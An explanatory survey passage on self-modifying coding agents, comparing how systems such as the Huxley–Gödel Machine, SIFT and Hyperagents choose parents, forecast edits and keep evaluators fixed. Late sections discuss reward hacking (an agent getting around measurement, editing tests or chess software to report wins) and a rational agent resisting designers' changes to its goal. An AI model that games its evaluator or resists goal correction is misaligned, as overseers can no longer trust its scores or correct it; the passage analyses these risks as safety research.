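### Asking for an edit of a certain size

Yin and colleagues tested whether models make mutations of a requested size. GPT-4o roughly followed the requested sizes, while GPT-3.5-turbo ignored them. The best handwritten prompt for GPT-4o specified how many lines to change and how many to leave alone, so the model didn't have to calculate these numbers. Without a requested size, both models tended to make extreme changes.

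Yin and colleagues then drew the requested percentage from a power law, as heavy-tailed mutation does, so that most requests were for small changes. Over five runs of 100 programs each, GPT-4o improved its programs faster with the best handwritten prompt than it had in earlier experiments with the instruction to "refine or redesign" them. With a prompt written by ChatGPT, it did slightly worse than in those experiments, and GPT-3.5-turbo gained nothing from either kind of prompt. Heavy-tailed requests therefore helped only when the model followed them, and not with every wording of the prompt.

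Siper and colleagues trained their model in two stages to control how much its edits changed a trading program's behaviour. It first learned from pairs of programs labelled by how differently they behaved, which produced a correlation of 0.31 between the requested strength and the resulting change. It then learned to prefer, among edited versions of the same program, the one whose change in behaviour was closest to the request, which raised the correlation to 0.82. At low strength, 86% of the trained model's edits adjusted a parameter. At high strength, fewer than 1% did, and most replaced a market indicator, swapped a comparison or rewrote the program's structure.

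This training would be expensive for coding agents. Siper and colleagues measured about 45,000 changes cheaply by running programs on stored market data. Testing one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine costs about $350, so 45,000 tests would cost about $16 million.

### Comparing attempts before editing

Another way to improve edits is to give the editor better evidence. The system described by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, uses three kinds:

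- one failed attempt, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine
- attempts by the same agent at two tasks, at least one of which it failed
- attempts at the same task by agents from two different lineages, at least one of which failed.

If one of the two agents solved the task, the other reads the successful attempt and adapts the useful behaviour to its own code without copying files. The system uses attempts already in the archive, so the comparisons need no extra tests. When choosing an agent's next test, the system favours tasks that some agent has already failed, so two lineages are more likely to have tried the same task.

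Comparing a failure with other runs can narrow down its possible causes. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. A guess based on that failure alone has a 10% chance of finding the fault. If a second failure has the same cause and the two tasks share only four of those parts, the chance rises to 25%. If instead another agent solved the first task and differs from the failed agent in only three of the ten parts, the chance is 33%. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of this kind, both types of comparison make a successful repair more likely.

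The proof assumes that the comparison is sound, which an editor can't always know. If the two failures have different causes, the parts they share may all be working, and an editor who relies on the comparison will look away from both faults. Liu and colleagues' simulations don't test this assumption, because they set the advantage of comparisons in advance and then measure how much it speeds up the search.

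In real runs, the system raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liu and colleagues report consistent gains over earlier methods on both Polyglot and SWE-bench. The rise to 93.3% reflects the whole search, including how it chooses parents, so it does not measure the value of the comparisons alone.

Directedness would be a misleading measure of edits based on two failures, because it can fall when the editor finds a cause that many failures share. In He's agent with a code library, another failure from the same family of tasks was as useful to the editor as the target failure. A better test would start from the same parent agents, give the editor either one failure or two, and compare the net score changes on held-out tasks.

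## The Huxley–Gödel Machine: choosing which agent to modify next

A good parent is one whose descendants will do well, but the Darwin Gödel Machine and the greedy system of Robeyns and colleagues choose parents largely by their own scores. Zhang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task. Still, a higher-scoring agent can have worse descendants. For example, a patch might help one agent solve three more tasks but leave its code so tangled that later edits keep breaking it, while a lower-scoring agent might keep logs that make its failures easy to diagnose.

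*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that evaluates an agent by its descendants' results as well as its own.

### How well a score predicts descendants

Wang and colleagues ran three systems, then analyzed the finished family trees. For each agent, they compared the best success rate among its descendants with the signal the system uses to choose parents. That signal is the agent's own score in the two older systems and a success rate pooled over the agent and its descendants in the Huxley–Gödel Machine. To avoid circularity, they left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant when calculating the pooled rate.

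The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The weighted figures give more influence to agents whose signal is based on more tests.

| Signal | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (greedy system) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
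| Pooled success rate (Huxley–Gödel Machine) | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

An agent's own score only weakly predicted how well its descendants would do, and the pooled rate predicted this better in every column. But the older systems give each working agent up to 60 tests, so a budget of 800 tests covers only about a dozen agents. The greedy system broke down on SWE-bench after 360 tests, or about six agents. With so few agents, chance could explain much of the difference between the rows.

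Noise also weakens any correlation. A score from 60 tests has a standard error of about 6 points, so it would predict descendants' scores imperfectly even if those depended only on the agent's true ability. Pooling descendants' results reduces this noise, because descendants share much of the agent's code, so their tests also partly test the agent. The higher correlations could therefore come from better measurement, and they don't prove that some agents are better than others at improving themselves.

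### Clade metaproductivity

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Mammals are a clade, and primates are a smaller one within it. The system's name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades in 1957. The clade metaproductivity of an agent $a$ is the expected score of the best agent that its clade will contain when the run ends:

$$\text{CMP}(a) = E\left[\max_{a' \in C_{\text{end}}(a)} U(a')\right].$$

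$C_{\text{end}}(a)$ is the clade at the end of the run, and $U$ is an agent's true success rate. The value also depends on the search rules, because a promising agent that the system never picks again will have no more children.

Nobody can know this value during a run, so the system estimates it from the tests so far. If the agents in the clade have together passed $n_S^C$ tests and failed $n_F^C$, the estimate is

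$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n_S^C}{n_S^C + n_F^C}.$$

Suppose agent A has solved 2 of 8 tasks, and its two children have solved 2 of 6 and 4 of 6. A's own success rate is 25%, but its clade has solved 8 of 20, or 40%.

The definition uses the best agent in the clade, while the estimate is an average. The system tests strong agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average and narrows this gap but can't close it. For example, if one agent has solved 8 of 10 tasks and its weaker relatives have solved 6 of 30, the estimate for the clade is 35%, although the owner would end up with an agent that solves about 80%.

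### Thompson sampling

Suppose the only alternative to A is agent B, which has no children and has solved 1 of 2 tasks. B has the higher success rate, but two tests say very little. The system handles this with Thompson sampling, a method that William Thompson published in 1933. For each agent, it draws a random success rate from the range that the clade's record makes plausible. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. Each draw comes from a Beta distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1:

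$$\text{Beta}\left(\tau(1+n_S^C),\ \tau(1+n_F^C)\right).$$

At the start of a run $\tau$ is 1. A's clade then has the distribution Beta(9, 13), with a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.10. B has Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.22. For a draw $x$ from A's distribution, the chance that B's draw is lower is $3x^2 - 2x^3$. Averaging over all values of $x$ gives

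$$P(\text{B wins}) = 1 - E[3x^2 - 2x^3] = 1 - 0.37 = 0.63.$$

So the system would modify B 63% of the time and A 37% of the time. If B then failed two more tests, it would have passed one of its four tests, and its chance of selection would fall to 34%. The system therefore tries agents whose quality is uncertain, but soon selects them less often if they do poorly.

The factor $\tau$ shifts the system from exploration to exploitation as the run goes on. It equals the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it is 2 at the halfway point and 10 when a tenth of the budget is left. A larger $\tau$ narrows both distributions around their means. With the same test results, B's chance rises to 68% when $\tau$ is 2 and about 86% when $\tau$ is 10. The narrowing favours B here, despite the lack of evidence for it, because the formula treats B's two tests as if they were many.

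Adding 1 to each count also gives an agent with no tests a mean of 0.50. On a benchmark where most agents solve 20% to 30% of tasks, that estimate is high, so the system tends to favour new agents.

### Separating creation from testing

The older systems create a child and immediately test it on a set number of tasks. A child that fails nine in a row still uses up the rest of its allotment. The Huxley–Gödel Machine instead decides at every step whether to create a new agent or run one more test on an existing one. With $N$ tests completed and $m$ agents in the archive, it creates an agent if

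$$N^{0.6} \ge m.$$

An archive of 10 agents therefore needs 47 tests before it can grow, and an archive of 50 needs 679. The average rises from about 5 tests per agent to about 14.

When the rule calls for a test, the system again uses Thompson sampling to choose the agent, but with each agent's own record instead of its clade's. At the start of a run, an agent that has failed all nine of its tests has a 2% chance of drawing a higher value than one that has solved 4 of 10. Weak agents are therefore rarely tested again, even though there is no fixed cut-off.

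When the budget runs out, the run halts and the system returns the agent with the highest first percentile, a success rate that the agent's true rate very probably exceeds. This percentile is 0.32 for an agent that has solved 3 of 3 tasks and 0.44 for one that has solved 30 of 50, so the system prefers the second agent despite its lower average.

Creation and testing can also run at the same time on different processors. Early results then look too good, because agents tend to finish easy tasks sooner than hard ones. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass their first ten tests and then decline, an effect that had almost disappeared after 50 tests. But 800 tests spread over about 55 agents average 15 each, so most agents would never reach 50.

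### The link to the Gödel machine

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than carrying on. Wang and colleagues prove that in a simplified setting, someone who knew every agent's true clade metaproductivity could make the same choices without searching for proofs. They assume that

- only the final agent's score matters, not anything earned along the way
- a test result does not depend on when the test takes place or what came before
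- the budget is finite and known, and every modification costs one unit of it
- proofs cost nothing, and the machine has full knowledge of how utility is defined.

In this setting, the machine compares a parent with its latest child and keeps one of them. Every later agent descends from the one it keeps, so the value of keeping an agent is the expected score of the final agent that results. This value is the agent's clade metaproductivity. The machine keeps whichever agent has the higher value, or the parent if they are equal.

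Wang and colleagues call the proof "a simple observation", and the theorem does assume away most of the difficulty. The real system has only a pooled average of past results to work from. The theorem requires no tests, but in practice testing usually uses more resources than anything else. Modifications also vary in how much work they involve, and one evolved agent carried out several rounds of changes within what counted as a single modification. The estimate is least useful when an agent is new, because until the agent has children, its clade contains only itself. The system therefore has to extend a lineage to find out whether it is productive.

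### Scores and computing cost

Wang and colleagues started all three systems from the same agent and allowed each 800 tests. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 wrote the changes and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, a large version of the open model Qwen3-Coder wrote the changes and a small version solved the tasks.

| System | SWE-bench score | CPU-hours | Polyglot score | CPU-hours |
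|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Greedy system | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley–Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, the percentages match 18 and 16 tasks out of 59, so its lead there would also be two tasks. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

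The saving in computing time is much larger, but all the systems were allowed the same number of tests. Wang and colleagues attribute the saving to running creation and testing in parallel, so the saving isn't evidence for choosing parents by clade. The experiments together cost about $5,000, less than a quarter as much as the original Darwin Gödel Machine run, though that run used a more expensive model.

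A longer run of 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench tasks gives clearer evidence that the whole system works. The run raised the score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the evolved agent solved 40.1% and the starting agent 34.8%. SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model.

With GPT-5, the evolved agent solved 48.8% of those 207 tasks. The best SWE-agent entry, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 48.3%, one task fewer. In the October 2025 preprint of *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, the evolved agent was one task behind. In both versions, it roughly matched the best human-designed agent on that leaderboard at the time. It is unknown how much clade metaproductivity contributed to this result, because the system also changed how it tested agents and no experiment varied only the choice of parent.

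### Ranking agents by pairwise comparison

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) uses a language model to judge each new agent before any test results arrive, because testing is slow. The judge compares the new agent's code with that of up to ten of the strongest agents in the archive, one at a time, and each time picks the agent it considers more likely to perform well. It doesn't see the benchmark tasks or any scores.

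The system, called SIFT, turns these wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method from 1952. Each agent gets a strength $\theta$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}.$$

An agent of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. The system then chooses parents with probability proportional to

$$\frac{e^{-r_b - r_a}}{1+v},$$

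where $r_b$ is the agent's rank according to the judge, $r_a$ is its rank by test score, and $v$ is the number of times it has already been a parent. The top rank is 0. An agent that the judge ranks first and the tests rank third, and that has never been a parent, has a weight of $e^{-2} = 0.14$. One ranked second by the judge and first by the tests, and used three times already, has a weight of $e^{-1}/4 = 0.09$. Until a new agent's results come in, the system uses its parent's score.

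Ten comparisons by GPT-5.4 cost about 44 cents, while a test on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6 with o3-mini as the coding model. With the same Qwen coding model as Wang and colleagues, SIFT scored 31.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark in 224 CPU-hours. The Huxley–Gödel Machine scored 30.5% in 347 CPU-hours, so SIFT reached about the same score with about a third less computing time.

Other comparisons show more clearly what the judge adds. With o3-mini, SIFT scored 35.1%, and three repeats scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. A single run without the judge scored 29.8%. Removing the penalty for reusing a parent lowered the score to 30.1%, so some exploration was necessary even with a good ranking.

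The clearest case for the judge comes from TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Fu and colleagues retested two agents from the same search three times each on the full benchmark:

| Agent | Score during search | Average on full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 29.2% |
| Highest score during search | 19 of 50 | 28.1% |
| Judge's first choice | 18 of 50 | 36.7% |

The agent with the highest search score was no better than the one the search started from. The judge had noticed that the agent's main new feature, a routine for checking answers, was switched off by default, which is a fault you can find by reading the code but not by looking at the score.

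The judge needs enough of the code to rank agents well. On Polyglot, the rank correlation between its ranking and the agents' real scores was 0.68 when it read complete files and 0.40 when it read only lists of changes. The judge also has to be a capable model. On TerminalBench, GPT-5 ranked agents about as well overall as GPT-5.4, but it ordered its own top five no better than chance. In SIFT's strongest runs, the judge was a more capable model than the one solving the tasks, so part of the gain came from the judge's greater capability.

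SIFT's judge also estimates how well an agent itself will perform, while the Huxley–Gödel Machine estimates how good the agent's descendants will be. In one Polyglot run, the agent the judge ranked highest had a middling score and went on to produce the best agent of the search, but one case doesn't show that judges can recognise which agents will have good descendants. A single ranking also hides trade-offs, such as an edit that helps with long debugging tasks but harms short repairs.

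### Predicting the effect of an edit

In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) try to improve the child before testing it, without changing how the parent is chosen. They add a forecasting program to an existing self-modifying system. The program gives a frozen language model the parent's code and results, the history of earlier edits and a draft of the new edit. For each coding task, the model estimates the probabilities that the child will solve it, fail it, not finish, or submit nothing.

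Averaging the probabilities of success gives a predicted score $\hat{y}$. The system subtracts the forecaster's average past error, $b$, and asks for one revision of the draft if

$$\hat{y} - b < y_{\text{parent}}.$$

Suppose the parent solved 40% of the tasks and the forecast for the child is 45%, but past forecasts have been 10 points too high on average. The corrected forecast is 35%, below the parent's score, so the meta agent, the part of the system that writes changes, gets the task-by-task predictions and revises its draft. The system then tests the child regardless of the final forecast, so a bad forecast can waste a revision but can't keep a good agent out of the archive.

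In one run, a draft left part of a prompt outside its quotation marks, which made the program invalid. The forecaster gave every task an 88% chance of not finishing. The meta agent repaired the error, and the child solved 11 tasks.

The forecaster also changes during the run. Every five generations the meta agent writes a new version, which can replace the current one only if it predicts the next five edits better. New versions made smaller errors in 19 of 28 comparisons. A forecaster that had evolved on paper reviewing and robotics raised accuracy on held-out mathematics grading tasks by 4 points compared with a fresh one.

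Xie and colleagues ran each version of the system five times on Polyglot, for 40 generations per run. They measured the best score so far, averaged over the whole run, so finding good agents early raises the result. The median was 0.306 with forecasts and 0.210 for the original system. On 166 held-out tasks, the final agents beat the starting agent by 13.3 points with forecasts and by 5.4 points in the original system.

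Forecasting more than tripled language model use, from about 49 million tokens (the units of text that these models process) to 170 million. With equal token budgets, its lead in average best score shrank from 46% to 11%. Much of the benefit may also have come from a second look at the draft. A version that revised every draft once, without a forecast, reached about 0.26. The 95% interval for the difference between that version and the one with forecasts ran from −0.07 to +0.09, so the forecasts may have added nothing to this measure.

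The quality of the children gives somewhat better support. In the original system, 5% of children solved at least four of their first ten tasks. That share was 35% when the meta agent revised every draft without forecasts and 57.5% when it did so with them. But the forecasts cover only the next child, so a draft that would lower the score now and make larger gains possible later still triggers a revision. Xie and colleagues suggest extending the forecasts to whole sequences of edits.

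## Hyperagents: which parts may change and which stay fixed

The Huxley–Gödel Machine and SIFT choose parents by human-written rules that the agents cannot change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that diagnoses failures and decides what to change is also fixed. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues make that step modifiable.

A fixed diagnosis does less harm in programming, where skill at the task also helps an agent modify itself. An agent that learned to write better poetry would be no better at modifying itself. A second system could improve the diagnosis, but then that system would be fixed, and adding a third to improve the second would leave the third fixed.

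A hyperagent avoids this by putting the meta agent in the same program as the task agent, which solves the tasks. The meta agent can then rewrite both itself and the task agent.

The first hyperagent is simple. Its task agent calls the foundation model once and returns the response. Its meta agent can run shell commands and edit files. The meta agent receives the locations of the code and earlier test results, the number of iterations left, and an instruction to modify any part of the codebase. Every child that runs joins the archive.

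### What the agents could edit

| Open to change | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Prompts and the handling of answers | Foundation model |
| Tools | Tasks and their data |
| Memory and logs | Evaluator |
| Error handling and control flow | Rule for choosing parents |
| Number and order of calls to the foundation model | Number of iterations |

Zhang and colleagues kept the second column fixed for safety, to stop agents from gaming the evaluation, and to make runs comparable. The runs are only partly comparable, because agents can increase how many times they call the foundation model, up to a time limit. A hundred iterations of one version may therefore use much more computation than a hundred of another.

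The rule for choosing parents is close to that of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the S-shaped curve that turns scores into selection weights has its midpoint at the average score of the three best agents. If those three all score 80%, an agent at 80% is 4.2 times as likely to become a parent as one at 60% with the same number of children. With the midpoint fixed at 50%, it would be only 1.3 times as likely.

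Some meta agents added controls that nobody had asked for. One scheduled the size of its mutations by the number of iterations left. With more than five it considered fundamental changes, with three to five it refined what it had, and with fewer it made only bug fixes and safe adjustments. Others recorded scores across generations and kept notes on what had worked. In one run, a version that predicted whether conferences would accept papers was right 63% of the time but rejected too many. A later version accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent attributed this overcorrection to phrases such as "critical yet fair" in the prompt and replaced them with explicit grounds for rejection.

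### Learning the format and learning the task

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads an AI research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot while the robot learns to move. The agents practised writing formulas for walking forward, and in the held-out test they had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives median held-out scores from five runs of 100 iterations.

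| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agents learned about judging papers. The starting agent scored zero because it did not answer in the required format. An agent that uses the right format can get about half the answers right without any judgement. One evolved version accepted 99% of papers and scored 0.49, which leaves roughly 0.2 of the rise to attribute to better judgement. For comparison, a reviewing agent designed by people scored 0.630.

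The version with a fixed meta agent did significantly worse on both tasks, which supports letting the meta agent change. But that version kept the bare starting meta agent throughout, so it is a weak baseline. A fairer comparison is with the Darwin Gödel Machine after people had rewritten its diagnosis step for these tasks. The hyperagents scored higher than it did, but not significantly. Their main advantage was therefore that nobody had to adapt the diagnosis step by hand.

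### Transfer to mathematics grading

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether an improved meta agent is useful in a new field. The new task was to assign one of four grades to solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. From each earlier run they took one hyperagent, chosen for how much its descendants had improved on it, with quick gains counting for more. They kept its meta agent fixed and measured how much the best new task agent gained in 50 iterations.

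| Transferred from earlier runs | Median gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the earlier runs had produced something more general than skill at reviewing papers. The size of the gain is again easy to overstate. The agents started at zero because of the answer format, while random guessing among four grades would score 0.25. The bare meta agent usually failed to reach that score.

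When the meta agents could keep changing, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 after 200 iterations, while runs that began from scratch reached 0.610. The difference was not significant. Transfer saved time, but there is little sign that it led to better agents in the end.

Another test avoids the problem of answer format. Zhang and colleagues gave a transferred meta agent a working, human-designed grader. After 200 iterations, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%.

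### Letting agents choose the parents

In a separate trial, Zhang and colleagues also opened the rule for choosing parents. The system began by choosing parents at random, and the newest agent could rewrite the rule. These are the average held-out scores over paper review and robot reward design:

| Rule for choosing parents | Median score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
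| Rewritten by the agents | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Written by people | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

None of the differences was significant, so the trial does not show that the agents did better than random choice or that people did better than the agents.

The agents' rules were sensible, however. Within a few iterations, every run had adopted a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard method for balancing exploration and exploitation. It ranks each agent by

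$$\text{score} + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{c+1}},$$

where $c$ is the number of children the agent has, $N$ is the number that all agents have, and $w$ sets the weight of exploration. Take the four agents used earlier to illustrate the Darwin Gödel Machine, with scores of 50%, 30%, 40% and 20% and with 4, 0, 1 and 9 children. If the scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and $w$ is 1, their values are 1.74, 1.98, 1.83 and 0.52. The next parent is the second agent, which has no children yet.

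Later versions of the selection rule added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and some increased exploration by 40% when scores became too similar. Zhang and colleagues think this complexity made the rules too sensitive. The agents also had little evidence about which rules worked, since a selection rule's effect takes many generations to appear. The newest agent controlled the rule regardless of how good that agent was.

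### Four kinds of target

Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, classifies systems by the deepest thing they change:

1. Actions only. The system acts, but its rules stay the same.
2. Local rules, such as the weights of a neural network.
3. Control rules, or the mechanisms that make changes.
4. Evaluation criteria, which determine which changes to keep.

Koch counts the Darwin Gödel Machine as a system that changes its mechanisms, because it rewrites the code that makes improvements but takes its criteria from outside. Hyperagents belong in the same category, although they can change more of the mechanism. The trial with parent selection is a borderline case. Every working child enters the archive, so selection depends mostly on the rule for choosing parents. An agent that rewrites this rule changes part of the criterion, even though it cannot edit the test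 scores.

Koch finds no uncontroversial example of a current AI system that revises its own evaluation criteria. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose evaluators evolve alongside its agents, is a candidate, but it qualifies only if no fixed criterion determines which evaluators are adopted.

The classification also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If an outside program trains a model, the model does not modify itself, but the model and the program, taken as one system, do. Deep self-modification does not require self-knowledge, since a system can change a deep part of itself without understanding that part.

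A bad change to a local rule may spoil one skill. Deeper changes, to the self-modification mechanism itself, can do more lasting damage because they may impair the system's ability to notice and correct later mistakes.

### Marking the code that may change

A simple way to stop a system from changing its evaluator is to mark the code it may edit, as AlphaEvolve does. The user supplies a function that scores the results and a program with an "evolve block", the only region the system may rewrite. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) confirms that AlphaEvolve cannot modify the scoring function. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a study in algebraic geometry, the block contains only a function that turns a fixed list of measurements into a rank. The simulation, the measurements and the scoring are outside the block.

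Sometimes software draws the boundary. The system in *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) looks for better ways to divide a map into regions. An automated step placed the markers around the code that splits and merges regions, and left the code that loads data and computes the metrics outside. Another automated step wrote the evaluator. The search could not change the evaluator, but the evaluator's quality still depended on software that someone would have to check.

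In a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a coding agent tries to improve the training of a language model, and the division between what it may change and what stays fixed follows whole files. The agent edits one file, which contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop, so a person can review all the changes in one place. It may not edit a second file, which prepares the data and evaluates the result. People write the agent's instructions in a third. Every training run has the same time limit, so an edit cannot improve the result by making training run longer.

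AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's agent improve other programs, but the same restriction can apply to a program that rewrites itself. In *Curb your self-modifying code*, Christen (2022) built a prototype that allows changes only within specific regions and at specific transitions between code and data. These transitions matter because a self-modifying program edits its code as data, then runs the result. Christen says the design must allow enough freedom to find good solutions while restricting changes enough to avoid invalid or insecure code.

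Markers limit where a system may edit but not the size of a mutation, since the system may replace everything between them. They also need outside enforcement, because an agent that can run shell commands may be able to open any file on the machine, regardless of the comments in the code. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents' code in containers with a restricted workspace and no general access to the internet.

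### A model that edits its own weights

All these systems keep the foundation model fixed, whereas *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* lets it change. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, received its own graded answers to practice math problems. It could inspect its weights and internal activity, write code to change the weights, and run itself up to 20 times to test the result. The software blocked ordinary training methods and changes to the input and output layers. It also blocked edits that only rescaled a whole table of weights, which would act like a change in how randomly the model picks words.

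In each of eight sessions, the software tested the model's proposed edit once on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew five edits and submitted three. The best one raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 points, from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0 points. The best edit added 0.5 to one timing parameter in every layer of one type, after which fewer answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. Some of the gain may therefore come from more answers finishing within the available space rather than from better reasoning.

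Each submitted edit scored higher than the one before. This is weak evidence of cumulative improvement, because every session started from the original weights. Three independent improvements would come in rising order by chance one time in six.

The model also repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had filled eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The model found the damaged matrix and capped the extreme values in it, but also capped values in 19 other matrices. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%, so the unnecessary edits lowered accuracy by 22 points. The undamaged model did the diagnosis, so the experiment does not show that a damaged model can repair itself.

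Smaller models in the same family had one session each and did badly. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit, and the 4-billion-parameter model broke its working copy and withdrew. The 9-billion-parameter model, which alone decided whether to submit, submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. An outside rule rejecting any large drop in accuracy on held-out problems would have stopped that edit.

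In Koch's terms, these edits change local rules, because the original model writes every edit and the mechanism stays the same. *Self-WSP* (2026) instead lets a model with 0.8 billion parameters edit its own weights. The model uses the weights it adopts to make its next decision, so every edit to them also changes the editor. An outside program stops the process after a fixed number of proposals or a period without progress. At most 8 million values, about 1% of the model, may differ from the original. This limits the size of a mutation, but the eight noisy rows show that a small mutation can still do damage.

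### Would an agent preserve its goals?

There might be less need to lock agents' goals if agents had good reason to leave those goals alone. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when they would have such a reason. One of its examples is a chess program with a bug that lets it replace its goal with a function that always returns 1, the highest possible value.

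Suppose the program's expected reward is 0.6 per move if it plays well, and each later move counts for 90% as much as the one before. Playing on is worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. If the program replaced its goal, it would have no reason to play well and would earn perhaps 0.1 per move under the original goal, worth 1 in total. Under the new goal, the same play would score the maximum, 10. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways of comparing these options.

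| Agent | How it judges the future | Keep the goal | Replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming its behaviour will not change | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for changes in its behaviour | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it could damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent will make only changes that leave its actions equally good by its original goal. A Gödel machine reasons the same way, judging a new utility function by the old one.

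The proof assumes that the agent chooses optimally and knows what each modification will do. Current language models fall far short of this. The editing models described earlier predicted few of the tasks their edits would break, so even a model whose edits were meant to preserve its goal could damage it by mistake.

Preserving an agent's goal also does not protect the evaluator. Everitt and colleagues point out that their result covers the goal but not the information that feeds into it. A realistic chess program whose goal is a high reported reward would keep that goal, but might alter the chessboard software to report wins. A coding agent could likewise keep the goal of a high test score and edit the tests.

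A realistic agent will also resist its designers' attempts to change its goal, even if they gave it the wrong one. It may even stop itself from exploring, because trying uncertain options usually lowers the reward it expects. In an evolving system, that would be a reason to keep the rule for choosing parents out of the agent's control.

### Does a fixed evaluator limit improvement?

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed parts restrict what hyperagents can become. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and they think the fixed tasks and scoring may be the cause. A test suite that every agent passes cannot show which agent is better. They suggest letting tasks, evaluators and search rules evolve along with the agents.

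The experiments do not show that the evaluator was what limited progress, since no run allowed it to change. The frozen foundation model could also have limited progress, and so could the tasks, since human reviewers often disagree about papers and no agent could predict every decision. The only outer part allowed to change was the choice of parents, and changing it brought no measurable gain over the handwritten rule.

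Another difficulty is logical, and Koch calls it the evaluative lock. A system needs some criterion for approving a new criterion. If it uses the old one, the old one still governs, but if it uses another, that one needs its own justification. Some standard must therefore stay fixed while the system judges each change, although a later change may replace it.

An evaluator can still improve if someone other than the agents approves the new version. An owner could add harder tasks once most agents solve the existing ones, then retest the best agents in the archive so their scores stay comparable. This keeps the evaluator useful without letting an agent raise its score by lowering the standard.

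An evaluator can be unsound even if the agent cannot modify it, because the agent can still get around the measurement, as one did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a system similar to AlphaEvolve, requires people to design an "unhackable evaluator" before the search begins. That may be feasible for a mathematical construction that a program can check exactly, but it is much harder for paper review, where the correct answers are past human decisions, including any biases in them. Held-out papers would not reveal those biases, because their labels come from the same process.

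## The Statistical Gödel Machine: when to accept a change and when to stop

Even an evaluator that no agent can alter will approve useless edits if it tests enough of them. Suppose the owner of the example coding agent tests 100 edits that have no effect, using a test that wrongly approves a useless edit 5% of the time. On average five edits will pass, and the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 0.994.$$

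The owner could lower the error rate of each test to 0.05%, which brings the chance of an error across the whole run back to about 5%. But stricter tests need more tasks. If an edit changes 22% of all results, as the line-editing tool did, a measured gain of 6 percentage points needs about 165 tasks to pass at the 5% level and about 660 to pass at the 0.05% level.

### An error allowance for the whole run

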